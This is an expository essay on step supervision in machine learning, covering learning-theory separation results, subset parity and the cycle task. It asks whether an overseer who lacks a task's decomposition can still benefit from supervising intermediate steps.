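# Step Supervision When the Overseer Does Not Know the Steps

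## Step supervision, decompositions and what an overseer has to know

Step supervision means training a machine-learning system on the intermediate steps of a task as well as on its final answer. It interests people who work on AI safety because AI systems are taking on work that people find hard to check, and a training signal about the steps gives an overseer (the person, group or trusted system that supplies the training signal or judges the work) some control over how a system reaches its results. Learning theorists have proved that some tasks are infeasible to learn from final answers alone but easy when the training data also include the steps. Their proofs start from a decomposition, which splits the task into an ordered set of steps, each easy given the input and the earlier steps. It is unclear who would supply a decomposition for a task that exceeds human ability.

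A small puzzle called subset parity makes the difficulty concrete. The input is a string of bits, of which only some positions count, and the task is to say whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. Nobody tells the learner which positions count. In the version that Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) studied in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, half of them do, so a string of 8 bits has 4 relevant ones. Suppose these are positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, in bold here:

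| Position | 1 | **2** | **3** | 4 | **5** | 6 | 7 | **8** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | **1** | **0** | 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The relevant bits contain two 1s, an even number, so the final label is 0 (writing 0 for even and 1 for odd). Someone who counted all eight positions would find five 1s and get it wrong. Wies and colleagues break the task up as a binary tree, which pairs neighbouring relevant bits and then pairs the results:

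1. Positions 2 and 3 hold 1 and 0. That is odd, so the label is 1.
2. Positions 5 and 8 hold 0 and 1. That is odd, so the label is 1.
3. The two labels so far are 1 and 1. That is even, so the label is 0, which is the final answer.

Each step is easy, but writing the first label requires knowing that positions 2 and 3 both matter. There are 70 ways to choose 4 positions out of 8, and someone who has only a device that prints correct final labels cannot supply a single step label. The other decompositions, such as pairing the four bits in either of two other ways or keeping a running tally, all require knowing the same four positions. Anyone who knows enough to write the step labels for this puzzle therefore knows the whole solution and does not need a trained model. Real tasks are less extreme, because people can often work through cases one at a time without being able to state the general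 rule.

### Demonstrating steps and grading them

Outcome training scores only the final answer. In the puzzle, it would use the string 11010011 with the label 0, and many similar pairs. "Step supervision" refers to two quite different practices. Step demonstrations show the correct content of every intermediate step, here 1, 1, 0. Step grading scores the steps the model itself wrote.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares the first two to learning mathematics from a master. One student sees only the finished statements and proofs, while another also sees the false starts, test examples and half-built ideas. Step grading would be a third arrangement, where the student does the work and the master marks it line by line.

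Uesato, Kushman and colleagues used both forms in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained language models to imitate human-written solutions to grade-school problems, and paid annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake in model-written solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used grading on a much larger scale, with about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to harder mathematics problems.

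An overseer needs to know less to grade a step than to demonstrate one. How much less depends on what a good grade means. Suppose a model working on the 8-bit puzzle writes that positions 1 and 4 hold the same value. Anyone can confirm this, but only a grader who knows which positions are relevant can tell that the step is useless. In actual grading schemes, graders judge both correctness and progress. Lightman and colleagues' labelers gave a neutral mark to a step that was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive mark only if it also moved towards the solution. Uesato and colleagues counted any step that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution as a major mistake. To judge progress in this way, a grader needs some idea of where the solution is going, which is already part of a decomposition.

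Most of the theorems are about demonstrations. Much of the recent theory uses the framework of *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, by Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), which models a target function that produces its answer one token at a time. The learner sees either the whole chain of tokens or just the last one, and is tested only on the last one. The true target function generates the steps, so they are correct by construction and the question of who found them does not arise. *CoT Information* (2025) also gives the learner the target function's own step-by-step execution, and in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (November 2026) the learner observes the entire chain. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) is an exception, because it compares data that include a reward for each step a system took with data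 that include only the total.

In language-model training, by contrast, work on step supervision is mostly about grading. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reviews the field of models that predict step grades. Their training labels come from people, automated methods or both, and developers use the predictions to choose among candidate solutions or as rewards in further training.

The term "process supervision" is used for both grading and demonstration. Lightman and colleagues use it to mean grading. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use it for training on ground-truth intermediate steps, which is demonstration. A theorem about demonstrations does not automatically support grading, even though the two share a label. A demonstration supplies a good step even if the model would never have written one, whereas a grade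 on a free-form step can reward only what the model produces by itself.

### Finding, carrying out and checking

An overseer may be able to find a decomposition, to carry out its steps, or to check steps that someone else proposes. People often have one of these abilities without another. Many can check that each line of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes follows from the ones before, though they would never have found the proof. Schoolchildren can carry out long division without being able to invent it. A building contractor can divide the work on a house into foundations, wiring and plumbing, and put them in a workable order, without being able to wire a socket.

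Step demonstrations need somebody who has found the decomposition and somebody who can carry it out on every training example. Step grading needs somebody who can check the steps and, where the grade rewards progress, some ability to find the decomposition. Outcome training needs none of these abilities, as long as the result can be scored reliably. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where developers can optimise a layout against measured power consumption and chip area, but supervising the design process would take detailed expert knowledge. For long-range forecasts or policy decisions, there may be no result to score in time, which is one reason the research organisation Ought has argued for supervising process instead.

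For tasks beyond human ability, the most important case is an overseer who can check steps but could not have found them. The two grading studies are weaker evidence about this case than they first appear, because such an overseer has no reference solution and often no known answer. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution, which is somebody else's decomposition. Even with that help, and on grade-school problems, the researchers discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labelers towards one path, but provided the correct final answers. They also used only labelers who matched the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time on a screening test.

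In an early phase of Lightman and colleagues' procedure, labelers could write their own step when every step the model offered was bad. The resulting solutions often got stuck, either in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress or in bad steps that needed constant human attention. This fits the idea that people can recognise a bad step more easily than they can write a good one. It is weak evidence, though, because the procedure also continued from randomly chosen acceptable steps, and the model may have been as much at fault as the labelers.

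A program can also serve as the checker. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and counts the steps of a proof as correct up to the first one that Lean rejects. This yielded 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs with no human annotation. Proofs are a favourable case because a proof is valid only if every step follows from earlier ones, and few other kinds of work have such a good checker.

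### What "infeasible to learn" means

A learning algorithm takes in examples and returns a rule for answering new inputs. It needs both examples and computation, and much confusion about step supervision comes from conflating these two requirements. The algorithm's sample complexity, written *m*(ε, δ), is the smallest number of examples that ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Its computational complexity is the amount of calculation it does with those examples.

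Either quantity can grow polynomially with the size *d* of the problem, which means no faster than some fixed power such as *d*³, or exponentially, like 2 to the power *d*. As *d* goes from 20 to 40 bits, *d*³ rises from 8,000 to 64,000, while 2 to the power *d* rises from about a million to about a trillion. Theorists treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible. This convention is rough. For example, Wies and colleagues' guarantee for learning with steps contains the sequence length raised to a power above 16, which would be useless if training really took that long.

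In their experiments it took far less. They trained transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models, on subset parity. They counted the training updates until accuracy passed 60%, after which it soon became nearly perfect.

| Input bits | Updates with step labels | Updates with final labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 185 |
| 16 | 333 | about 212,000 |
| 32 | 1,480 | no learning after 2 million |
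| 64 | about 11,000 | no learning within 100,000 |
| 128 | about 58,000 | no learning within 100,000 |

At 8 bits, step labels cut the number of updates by a little over half. Without them, every two extra bits multiplied the number of updates by four to eight, and 18 bits took about 1.5 million. With them, each doubling of the length, from 8 bits up to 128, multiplied the number by four to eight.

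The gap comes from the size of the search, not from a shortage of examples. Each final label rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so a dozen random examples will nearly always single out the right set among the 70 possibilities for 8 bits. But a 64-bit string has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 32 relevant positions. A learner that also sees the first step label only has to find which pair of positions it matches, and there are 2,016 pairs.

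Even the search is hard only for some methods. Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve simultaneous equations, can learn parity by treating each example as an equation about which bits count. It needs a number of examples proportional to *d* and about *d*³ operations. Their hardness result for parity applies to methods that adjust a model in small steps to reduce its average error, as neural-network training usually does. Theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn certain other tasks from final answers.

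The same distinction between the number of examples and the amount of computation applies well beyond parity. Hanneke and colleagues proved that when the learner sees the whole chain, the number of examples required need not grow with the chain's length, provided the class of possible step rules has finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how rich a class is). Joshi and colleagues had shown that when the learner sees only final answers, the number grows at most in proportion to the length. For the simple step rules they examine most closely, they say the main advantage of seeing the steps is that learning takes less computation.

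*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) contains a bound that connects the two sample costs directly. For chains of *M* binary tokens,

*m*(final answers, ε) ≤ (40*M*/ε) · (1 + *m*(steps, ε/24)).

The proof converts a learner that needs to see steps into one that doesn't. Given *n* examples without steps, the new learner fills in the missing steps in every possible way, runs the original learner on each version, and keeps whichever resulting rule best predicts fresh final answers. One version contains the true steps, so the candidates include a good rule, and picking it out takes only moderately many extra examples. But there are 2 to the power *nM* versions, which is already about a million for ten examples with two hidden labels each, as in the 8-bit puzzle. An overseer who supplies the steps spares the learner this search. In this framework, at a fixed error level, an exponential advantage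 for step demonstrations therefore has to be an advantage in computation.

That leaves two questions about an overseer who cannot break the task down. The first is whether the separations, the proofs that a task is feasible to learn with one kind of supervision and infeasible with another, help such an overseer, since the advantage they establish comes from steps the overseer does not have. The second is whether the only alternative is outcome training, in which the model has to find its own steps. Outcome training is convenient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a program can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks automatically, and that this helped make such training central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. But splitting up a task is itself a task, as Ought observes, and an AI system could propose a decomposition for the overseer to check.

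## Learning theory: where the proofs assume a known decomposition

Wies and colleagues proved one of the strongest separations for step demonstrations. They showed that for some tasks, no polynomial-time learner can succeed from final answers alone, but a simple neural network can when the training data also show the steps. Each part of the proof relies on something the overseer must already have.

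### Learning from the true earlier steps

The proof uses a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a running summary forward. It reads the input and then the step labels, and at each position after the input it predicts the next label. During training it always reads the true earlier labels, even where its own predictions were wrong, a practice called teacher forcing. At test time it has no labels, so it reads its own predictions instead.

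For subset parity with 32 bits, of which 16 are relevant, the binary tree has 8 labels for pairs, 4 for groups of four, 2 for groups of eight and 1 for the final answer. For every training string, the overseer has to write 14 correct labels besides the answer. The labels must also come in a fixed order, so that the ninth, for example, always combines the same two earlier ones. The overseer doesn't have to say which two, because the network learns which inputs each label combines.

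Teacher forcing has an obvious danger. A network that has only ever read true labels might make one slip at test time and go wrong from there on. Wies and colleagues' Lemma 1 limits the damage. Let *p*ₜ be the probability, over random inputs, that the network gets step *t* wrong when it reads the true earlier labels. For *k* steps, counting the answer as the last,

P(wrong final answer at test time) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ.

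To see why, suppose that on some input the network would get every step right when given the true labels. Its first prediction is then the true first label, so at the second step it gets the same input as in training, and so on to the end. So the final answer can be wrong only if the network gets at least one step wrong even when given the true labels. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. With 15 steps and an error rate of 0.1% on each, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

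The *p*ₜ measure disagreement with the overseer's labels. If the overseer wrongly believes that position 7 is relevant and writes labels to match, the network can learn those labels perfectly, and the lemma then limits only how far the network departs from the wrong labels. The overseer needs correct steps that end in the correct answer. The number of steps is also limited, because the errors add up. For a chain of a million steps, keeping the bound at 1% requires an average error rate of one in a hundred million per step.

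### Steps that depend on only a few earlier results

Lemma 1 is useful only if the network can learn each step. Wies and colleagues ensure this by requiring every label to depend on at most *N* positions in the sequence so far, where *N* stays constant as the task grows. Their measure of how hard a step is to learn rises polynomially with sequence length but exponentially with *N*. The number of training updates in their guarantee rises with the square of that measure.

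For the parity of a pair, *N* is 2. If *s* is the sum of the two bits, then 2(*s* − 1)² − 1 equals 1 when *s* is 0 or 2 and −1 when *s* is 1, so a simple curve separates even from odd. Without the decomposition, the answer depends on half of the input bits at once, so *N* grows with the input and the guarantee becomes exponential.

This condition excludes many correct and sensible decompositions. An overseer might split the 16 relevant positions into two groups of eight and label the parity of each group. A person would find those labels very helpful, but each depends on a quarter of the input, and if the overseer splits longer strings the same way, the guarantee still gets exponentially worse. To satisfy the theorem, the overseer has to keep dividing the task until every piece is small for the learner. People can often name the main stages of a long project, but a plan at that level would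 not meet the condition. Wies and colleagues use a number of step labels proportional to the length of the input in their parity result, and they leave open whether a constant number could bring a similar advantage.

### Every function that a fast algorithm can compute

The main theorem extends this from parity to every function computable in polynomial time. Any such function has a polynomial-size Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Wies and colleagues list the gates so that each one comes after the gates that feed it, and use each gate's output as a step label. A gate with many inputs can be split into a small tree of gates with few inputs, so each label depends on a constant number of earlier values. The recurrent network can then learn the function with polynomially many examples and updates.

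To write those labels, the overseer must already have a circuit that solves the task, run it on every training input, and record what each gate outputs. The theorem shows that a network can copy an algorithm from such a record without being shown the wiring, but an overseer who doesn't have the algorithm can't produce the record.

Proving that step supervision can succeed where answer supervision fails requires tasks that no efficient learner can learn from answers alone. One source of such tasks is the pseudorandom function, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to construct in 1986. Anyone who holds the function's secret key can compute it quickly, but its outputs look random to anyone else with limited computing power. A learner that sees only inputs and outputs can therefore do barely better than guessing, unless the cryptography behind the construction fails. Step labels,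 written by an overseer who has the key, make the function learnable by revealing intermediate results of the computation a few bits at a time.

Teaching a circuit gate by gate is a much older idea. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988), Rivest and Sloan described a teacher who breaks a concept into sub-concepts, one for each gate of a Boolean circuit, and teaches one per lesson from labelled examples. They state explicitly that the teacher supplies this breakdown. The learner builds each new sub-concept from those it already has, in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. The resulting program either answers correctly or replies "I don't know", and with high probability it seldom gives the second reply.

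Neural network researchers reached the same idea through failed training runs. In *Knowledge Matters* (2016), Gülçehre and Bengio used images containing three small shapes and asked whether all three were the same. Networks trained only on the yes-or-no answers stayed near chance, while networks that first learned which shape was where could solve the task. They suggested that such hints keep training out of bad local minima, which are settings that no small adjustment improves. They could supply the hints because they had generated the images. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) then proved that, for tasks combining classification with parity, training on answers alone does not converge within a polynomial number of gradient updates. They also showed that intermediate labels give the updates a much clearer signal, but they did not prove that training then succeeds. Wies and colleagues later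 proved that it does.

### What the steps save

The 32-bit puzzle shows where the advantage comes from. There are 601,080,390 ways to choose 16 relevant positions out of 32. A learner that gets only final answers and tests candidates one by one may have to go through all of them. The first step label depends on two positions, so there are only 496 pairs to test. Later labels can combine earlier labels, so the number of pairs rises with each step and reaches 1,035 for the last one. Over all 15 labels, the learner tests at most 11,255 pairs.

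The number of examples changes far less, because each one eliminates about half of the wrong candidates still standing.

| | Final answers only | All 15 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates to test | 601,080,390 sets of positions | at most 11,255 pairs |
| Examples that leave less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong candidate fitting them all | 40 | 24 |

Seeing the steps reduces the number of examples from 40 to 24 and the number of candidates by a factor of more than 50,000. Forty answers are enough to determine the 16 positions, but finding the positions from those answers is not easy.

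For parity, Gaussian elimination, which Kim and Suzuki point to, is a shortcut even for the search. For 32 bits, it needs slightly more than 32 random examples and on the order of 33,000 elementary operations. A learner using it needs no step labels, but the labels it does use must be free of noise, since a single false one can spoil the result.

The parity gap therefore concerns learners that improve by small adjustments. Such a learner needs some sign that it is getting closer, and parity gives almost none. A guess that includes 15 of the 16 relevant positions and no others predicts the answer no better than chance. Wies and colleagues note that their negative result for parity covers full gradient descent, which averages over all inputs before each update. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which updates on samples, because Abbe and Sandon (2020) showed that this method can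 learn parities from a complex, specially designed starting point. Proving a gap for every efficient algorithm requires tasks like the pseudorandom functions, and so depends on unproved assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory.

### Enough answers, too much computation

Joshi and colleagues separate the two requirements more fully. In their framework, a single next-token rule, applied *T* times, produces a chain of *T* tokens that ends in the answer. They call a class of rules *end-to-end learnable* if some learner that sees only inputs and answers reaches error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any true rule in the class and any input distribution. *Chain-of-thought learnable* means the same for a learner that sees the whole chain during training.

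If the class contains a finite number |*F*| of rules, then in both cases it is enough to have

*m* = (2/ε) · (ln |*F*| + ln(1/δ))

examples. The learner picks any rule that fits all the answers it has seen. A rule with an error rate above ε fits *m* random answers with probability at most (1 − ε) to the power *m*, so with enough examples it is unlikely that any bad rule survives. The length of the chain does not enter the formula, because the same rule applies at every step. If each step could follow a different rule, the number of examples would grow with the number of steps.

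Joshi and colleagues apply this to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In their version, a machine with *S* internal states follows a table with 3*S* entries, one for each combination of current state and symbol read. Each entry gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. A machine with 10 states has 30 entries with 60 possible values each, so there are about 2 × 10⁵³ such machines. With ε and δ both at 1%, the formula gives about 25,500 examples. This number is the same with or without the steps, and whether the machine runs for a hundred steps or a million.

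A learner that sees the full record can fill in the machine's table entry by entry, because each recorded step shows what the machine did in one state on one symbol. A learner that sees only answers has to find a machine that fits them among 2 × 10⁵³ candidates, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for machines in general.

For a simpler class, linear thresholds, Joshi and colleagues prove that no efficient way exists, given a standard assumption. A linear threshold rule multiplies each of the last *d* bits by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a certain level. The weights can be any real numbers, but on *d* bits they produce only finitely many different rules, and the logarithm of that number is at most of order *d*². So on the order of *d*² answers are enough, however long the chain is.

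The computation is also easy when the learner sees whole chains. Each token shows whether a weighted sum of known bits reached the level, which gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights. A hundred chains of 1,000 tokens give 100,000 inequalities, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds weights that satisfy them in polynomial time. When the learner sees only the answers, the intermediate bits are unknown too. The inequalities then contain products of unknown weights and unknown bits, so linear programming no longer applies.

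Other methods also fail if no efficient learner exists for circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates. Joshi and colleagues show that a single threshold rule, repeated many times, can imitate any such circuit, so an efficient learner for the answers would also be an efficient learner for the circuits. Theorists have good reason to think that none exists. Such a learner would undermine RSA encryption, for example. The assumption also follows from the supposed hardness of other problems, including one about finding short vectors in lattices, so it does not depend on any single cryptosystem.

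In all these cases, the answers already contain the information the learner needs, and a known decomposition saves the learner from having to search for a rule that fits them. An overseer who lacks the decomposition could not make up for it by collecting more answers, because somebody or something would still have to do that search.

### What the 2026 results change

Training on steps does sometimes reduce the number of examples needed. Hanneke and colleagues describe a class in which each rule has its own infinite string of bits, which the learner does not know. Given the beginning of its string, the rule outputs the next bit. A chain of *T* tokens therefore reveals *T* bits, while the answer reveals only one. For this class, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to *T* when learning from answers alone, but does not grow with *T* when learning from chains. They also show that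 almost any growth rate between constant and proportional occurs for some class. The reduction in examples can therefore be large for long chains, but it is far smaller than the exponential reduction in computation.

With chains, Hanneke and colleagues' bound does not depend on length, but it left open how few demonstrations are enough. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, settled that question, even for learners that have to get every token of the chain right. The number of examples needed is at most of order

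(*D* + log(1/δ)) / ε

for chains of any length, where *D* measures how rich the class of single-step rules is. This is also the worst-case cost of learning to predict just one step, so no general bound in terms of *D* can do better.

The learner in that proof is impractical because, for each new prompt, it must build a graph of all the chains the class could generate. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* replaces it with a majority vote among models, each fitted to a different random resample of the demonstrations. For chains of 1,000 tokens and δ at 1%, 18 models are enough. With binary tokens, the number of examples the method needs is within a constant factor of the best possible. The method assumes a procedure that finds a rule consistent with every demonstrated chain. Finding such a rule is easy for linear thresholds but may not be for other classes.

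These results help only an overseer who knows the steps, because they all assume that the demonstrations come from a rule that already solves the task. Even then, each demonstration has to contain the whole chain of steps.

Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study a different setting, where an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time. The learner predicts each answer, then sees either the correct answer or the whole correct chain, and aims to make few mistakes in total. For linear thresholds, the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee is of order *d*², with or without chains. But under the same assumption that Joshi and colleagues use, no efficient learner that sees only answers can guarantee a polynomial number of mistakes, while an efficient learner that sees chains makes at most on the order of *d*²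 log *d*. This is the clearest case where steps reduce only the computation needed. In the ordinary setting with random examples, learners with chains need on the order of *d* examples, while the upper bound for answers alone is of order *d*², so steps may also reduce the number of examples needed there.

The same paper contains an important exception for rules that involve chance. Doron-Arad and colleagues compare two rules that either repeat the last bit or flip it, one flipping with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4. A few visible steps are enough to tell them apart. But after 11 steps from an empty prompt, the final bit is 1 with probability 1/2 − 1/4096 under one rule and 1/2 + 1/4096 under the other. Telling the rules apart from final bits alone takes millions of examples, and about 16 times as many when the chain is two steps longer. If the number of steps is even,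 the final bit has the same probability of being 1 under both rules, so they cannot be told apart from final bits.

This is consistent with the bound from *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, in which hiding the steps only moderately increases the number of examples needed at a fixed error level. A learner that picks the wrong one of the two rules has an error rate only 1/2048 higher when predicting the final bit than one that picks the right rule. The missing information matters to the many overseers who want to know how the answer came about. For them, the claim that answers contain all the necessary information is too strong, because it holds for predicting answers but not, in general, for recovering the process that produced them.

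### Recordings in place of a plan

These theorems arguably don't require an explicit plan, because the learners in them receive only examples of the decomposition being carried out, never a description of it. An overseer could perhaps obtain such examples by recording someone who can do the task but cannot explain how, for instance through a programmer's keystrokes or a chemist's notebook. Joshi and colleagues compare their setting to behavioural cloning, in which a system learns by imitating a recorded expert.

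The objection is right that the theorems only require someone who can produce the correct labels, even if that person can't explain how. This makes the theorems more widely useful than they first seem. In the parity puzzle, a person who somehow always wrote down the correct 15 labels could teach the network without being able to name any relevant position.

The recordings must show every step, but much of an expert's work happens silently between visible actions. They must also come from a single rule within the learner's class, a condition that recordings of two experts with different methods may not meet. Joshi and colleagues list learning from a mixture of methods as an open question.

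When nobody can do the task, there are no human demonstrations to record. One substitute is to record people on easier cases and hope that the learner extends their method to harder ones. But the theorems guarantee accuracy only on new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, and with chains of the same length, so a learner that has seen perfect demonstrations on 8-bit strings has no guarantee on 32-bit strings. Joshi and colleagues suggest that using one rule at every step should make it possible to study such extensions, but they leave this to future work.

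Another substitute is the record of a rare success, such as a research team's notes from solving one case after years of trial and error. The notes would record the actual steps, but the theorems assume demonstrations on a random sample of cases, and a team that succeeds once by persistence or luck can't produce those on request.

A group of specialists looks more promising, since each might be able to do one part of a task that no individual could do alone. Their combined recordings could well satisfy the theorems, but only if somebody knows what the parts are and how the results of one feed into the next, which is the decomposition that the proofs assume. And if the specialists can complete the task together, it is not really beyond human ability.

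The hard tasks in the proofs avoid this problem because of how cryptographers make them. Outsiders cannot learn a pseudorandom function, but whoever chose the key can compute it and record every gate's output. Nobody has such a key for an unsolved problem in biology or engineering. An AI system that had learned to solve the problem could record its steps for another model to learn from, but it would have found those steps itself, and the overseer would still need a way to tell whether they were sound.

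## Learning theory: missing, unhelpful and mixed decompositions

The separations assume demonstrations that are complete, relevant and consistent. An overseer of a very hard task might have no steps to show, steps that are true but irrelevant, or solutions from several experts who work in different ways. How much of the advantage remains depends on which of these problems the overseer has.

### A scratchpad without instructions

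A language model can write intermediate text before its answer even if nobody has shown it what to write, and one might hope that this is enough for it to find the steps. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, argue that for some tasks it is not. They introduce a measure called the globality degree, which is roughly the number of input tokens that a learner must see together before they give any clue to the answer. For an input *X* of *n* tokens with answer *Y*, it is the smallest *k* for which some set *S* of *k* positions satisfies

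MI(*X*[*S*], *P*; *Y*) ≥ 1/*n*ᶜ

for some constant *c*. Here *P* records how often each token occurs in the input, and MI is mutual information, which is zero when one thing reveals nothing about another. The clue can be weak, as long as it does not fade faster than polynomially when the inputs grow. In the 32-bit parity puzzle, any 15 of the 16 relevant bits give no clue to the answer, so the globality degree is 16. The parity of all 32 bits is easy by this measure, because it follows from the number of 1s.

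Their main test is the cycle task. The input is a list of arrows between named points, and the question is whether the arrows lead from one given point to another. With six points, an input could be:

A→D, E→B, D→F, B→C, F→A, C→E. Does A lead to C?

The arrows from A go to D, then F, then back to A, so the answer is no. In general there are 2*n* points. Half of the inputs are two loops of *n* points, with one of the two given points in each. The other half are one loop of all 2*n* points, with the given points on opposite sides. Any *n* − 1 arrows look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least *n*.

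Abbe and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this task, using only the yes-or-no answers. Training time grew roughly exponentially with *n*. At *n* = 7, where the puzzle has only 14 points and a person can solve it with a pencil, a model with about 10 million parameters had still not learned the task after 100,000 updates on 512 new examples each.

The same kind of model scored much higher, at about 80% accuracy, on random graphs with 24 arrows among 24 points. Its answers closely followed a crude rule: answer no if the starting point has no outgoing arrow or the target has no incoming one, and yes otherwise. The rule alone scores about 82% on those graphs. On graphs made of loops, where the rule is useless, the model's accuracy fell to 50%. An overseer who looked only at the score on random graphs could have concluded that the model had learned to follow paths.

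Intermediate text might remove the barrier, and Abbe and colleagues consider two ways of providing it. An agnostic scratchpad gives the model room to write, but the training signal comes only from the final answer, so this is a form of outcome training. With an educated scratchpad, someone who knows the target chooses the contents and the model learns to reproduce them, so the contents are step demonstrations.

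The general claim about agnostic scratchpads is a conjecture. It holds that, for most natural kinds of input, training can efficiently bring a transformer above chance only if the globality degree stays constant as the inputs grow, with or without an agnostic scratchpad. The conjecture covers even a training method that tries every alternative to each token the model wrote, lets the model finish from there, and measures the effect on the answer. Proofs that outcome training finds the steps of some hard tasks seem to conflict with the conjecture.

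Their theorem is narrower and concerns a variant of the cycle task in which the points form either one loop or three. It applies to a transformer of polynomial size that starts from random settings and learns by gradient descent, with each update averaged over all inputs or over a very large batch. In polynomial time, such a model does not get noticeably better than the best constant guess, even with a scratchpad of polynomial length.

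The proof relies on symmetry. Before training, this kind of transformer treats all input positions alike, so if it could learn the task, it could also learn versions with blocks of the input swapped. But the correct answers to these different versions are almost uncorrelated. The average update is therefore nearly what it would be with random labels, and the difference shrinks exponentially as the loops get longer.

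This is good evidence that room to write is not enough for a model that starts with no relevant knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about current language models, which have already been trained on many worked solutions and so do not start from random settings. The experiments also compare educated scratchpads only with no scratchpad, so the case against agnostic scratchpads rests on theory.

### Steps from someone who knows the target

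Educated scratchpads work well in the same experiments. For parity, Abbe and colleagues used a running tally, in which each label combines the previous label with one new bit. Each step has a globality degree of only 2, and a small transformer learned the parity of the first 200 of 400 bits. For the cycle task, the scratchpad lists the points along the path until it reaches the target or returns to the start. This lowers the globality degree to 3, and the model learned the task easily even as the cycles grew.

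Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that an overseer could seldom write such a scratchpad. Anyone who can compute the right entries could usually give them to the model already filled in. They see only a narrow middle ground, where computing the entries takes too much work to do every time but is feasible for the training data. It may be wider than they suggest, since an organisation might well pay experts to write up a thousand cases so that a model can handle a million, but it does not include tasks that no expert can do.

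For such tasks, an overseer could still demonstrate steps on easier cases, but the results are mixed. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on paths of 6 steps in graphs with 24 points, then tested it on paths of 12 steps. It was perfect on the shorter paths and failed on the longer ones, although the input size and the method were the same.

They fixed this with an *inductive scratchpad*, which lets the model see only the question and the latest step when it writes the next one. The model then handled the longer paths. With similar formats, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 bits, and models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add numbers of up to 18. With an unusual way of writing the numbers, a model trained on up to 4 digits could handle up to 26. These gains are useful but limited, and the designer must know that repeating one operation solves the task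 and what information each repetition needs from the one before.

Training on easier cases can also help, even without any steps. When Abbe and colleagues trained a model on an even mixture of cycle tasks from *n* = 2 to *n* = 7, it began to learn the largest size within 30,000 updates, whereas training on only the largest size had taught it nothing after 100,000. In the mixture, a few arrows sometimes determine the answer, so the globality degree is lower. An overseer can use this method without a decomposition if somebody can produce problems of graded difficulty. But the mixture still included correct answers for the hardest size, and training with an educated scratchpad was much more efficient.

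### True steps that do not help

An overseer who does not know the decomposition could still write down correct intermediate results. In the 8-bit parity puzzle, positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 count. Suppose an overseer who does not know this labels other positions instead, for the same string, 11010011:

1. Positions 1 and 4 hold 1 and 1. That is even, so the label is 0.
2. Positions 6 and 7 hold 0 and 1. That is odd, so the label is 1.
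3. The two labels so far are 0 and 1. That is odd, so the label is 1.

Every step label is true, easy to compute and easy to check. But the overseer would have written the same step labels no matter which positions counted, so they rule out none of the 70 candidate sets. The learner still has to find the right set from the final labels, just as it would without the steps.

The labels would, however, be useful if the overseer had picked positions 1, 4, 6 and 7 because they are irrelevant and the learner knew this. The learner could then find the relevant positions by elimination, but only because the overseer already knew the solution. The value of a step therefore depends on how the overseer chose it as well as on whether it is true.

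*CoT Information* contains a formula for how much a set of steps is worth. Let *g* be the true rule, including the steps it writes. A rival is any other rule in the learner's class whose answers differ from those of *g* on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The CoT information is

*I*(ε) = the minimum, over all rivals *h*, of −ln P(*h* and *g* agree on every step and on the answer).

The rival that is hardest to tell apart from the true rule therefore sets the value. For a class of |*F*| rules, it plays the part that ε plays in Joshi, Vardi and colleagues' bound, and it is enough to have

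*m* = (ln |*F*| + ln(1/δ)) / *I*(ε)

examples. Suppose there are 1,000 rules, and every wrong one gives wrong answers on 2% of inputs. From answers alone, *I* is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, and with δ at 1% the formula gives 570 examples. If each wrong rule also differs from the true one somewhere in its steps or answer on 40% of inputs, *I* rises to 0.51, and 23 examples are enough. The same paper proves a matching lower limit. With fewer than ln(1/δ)/*I*(ε) examples, there is a chance of at least δ that some rival fits everything the learner has seen.

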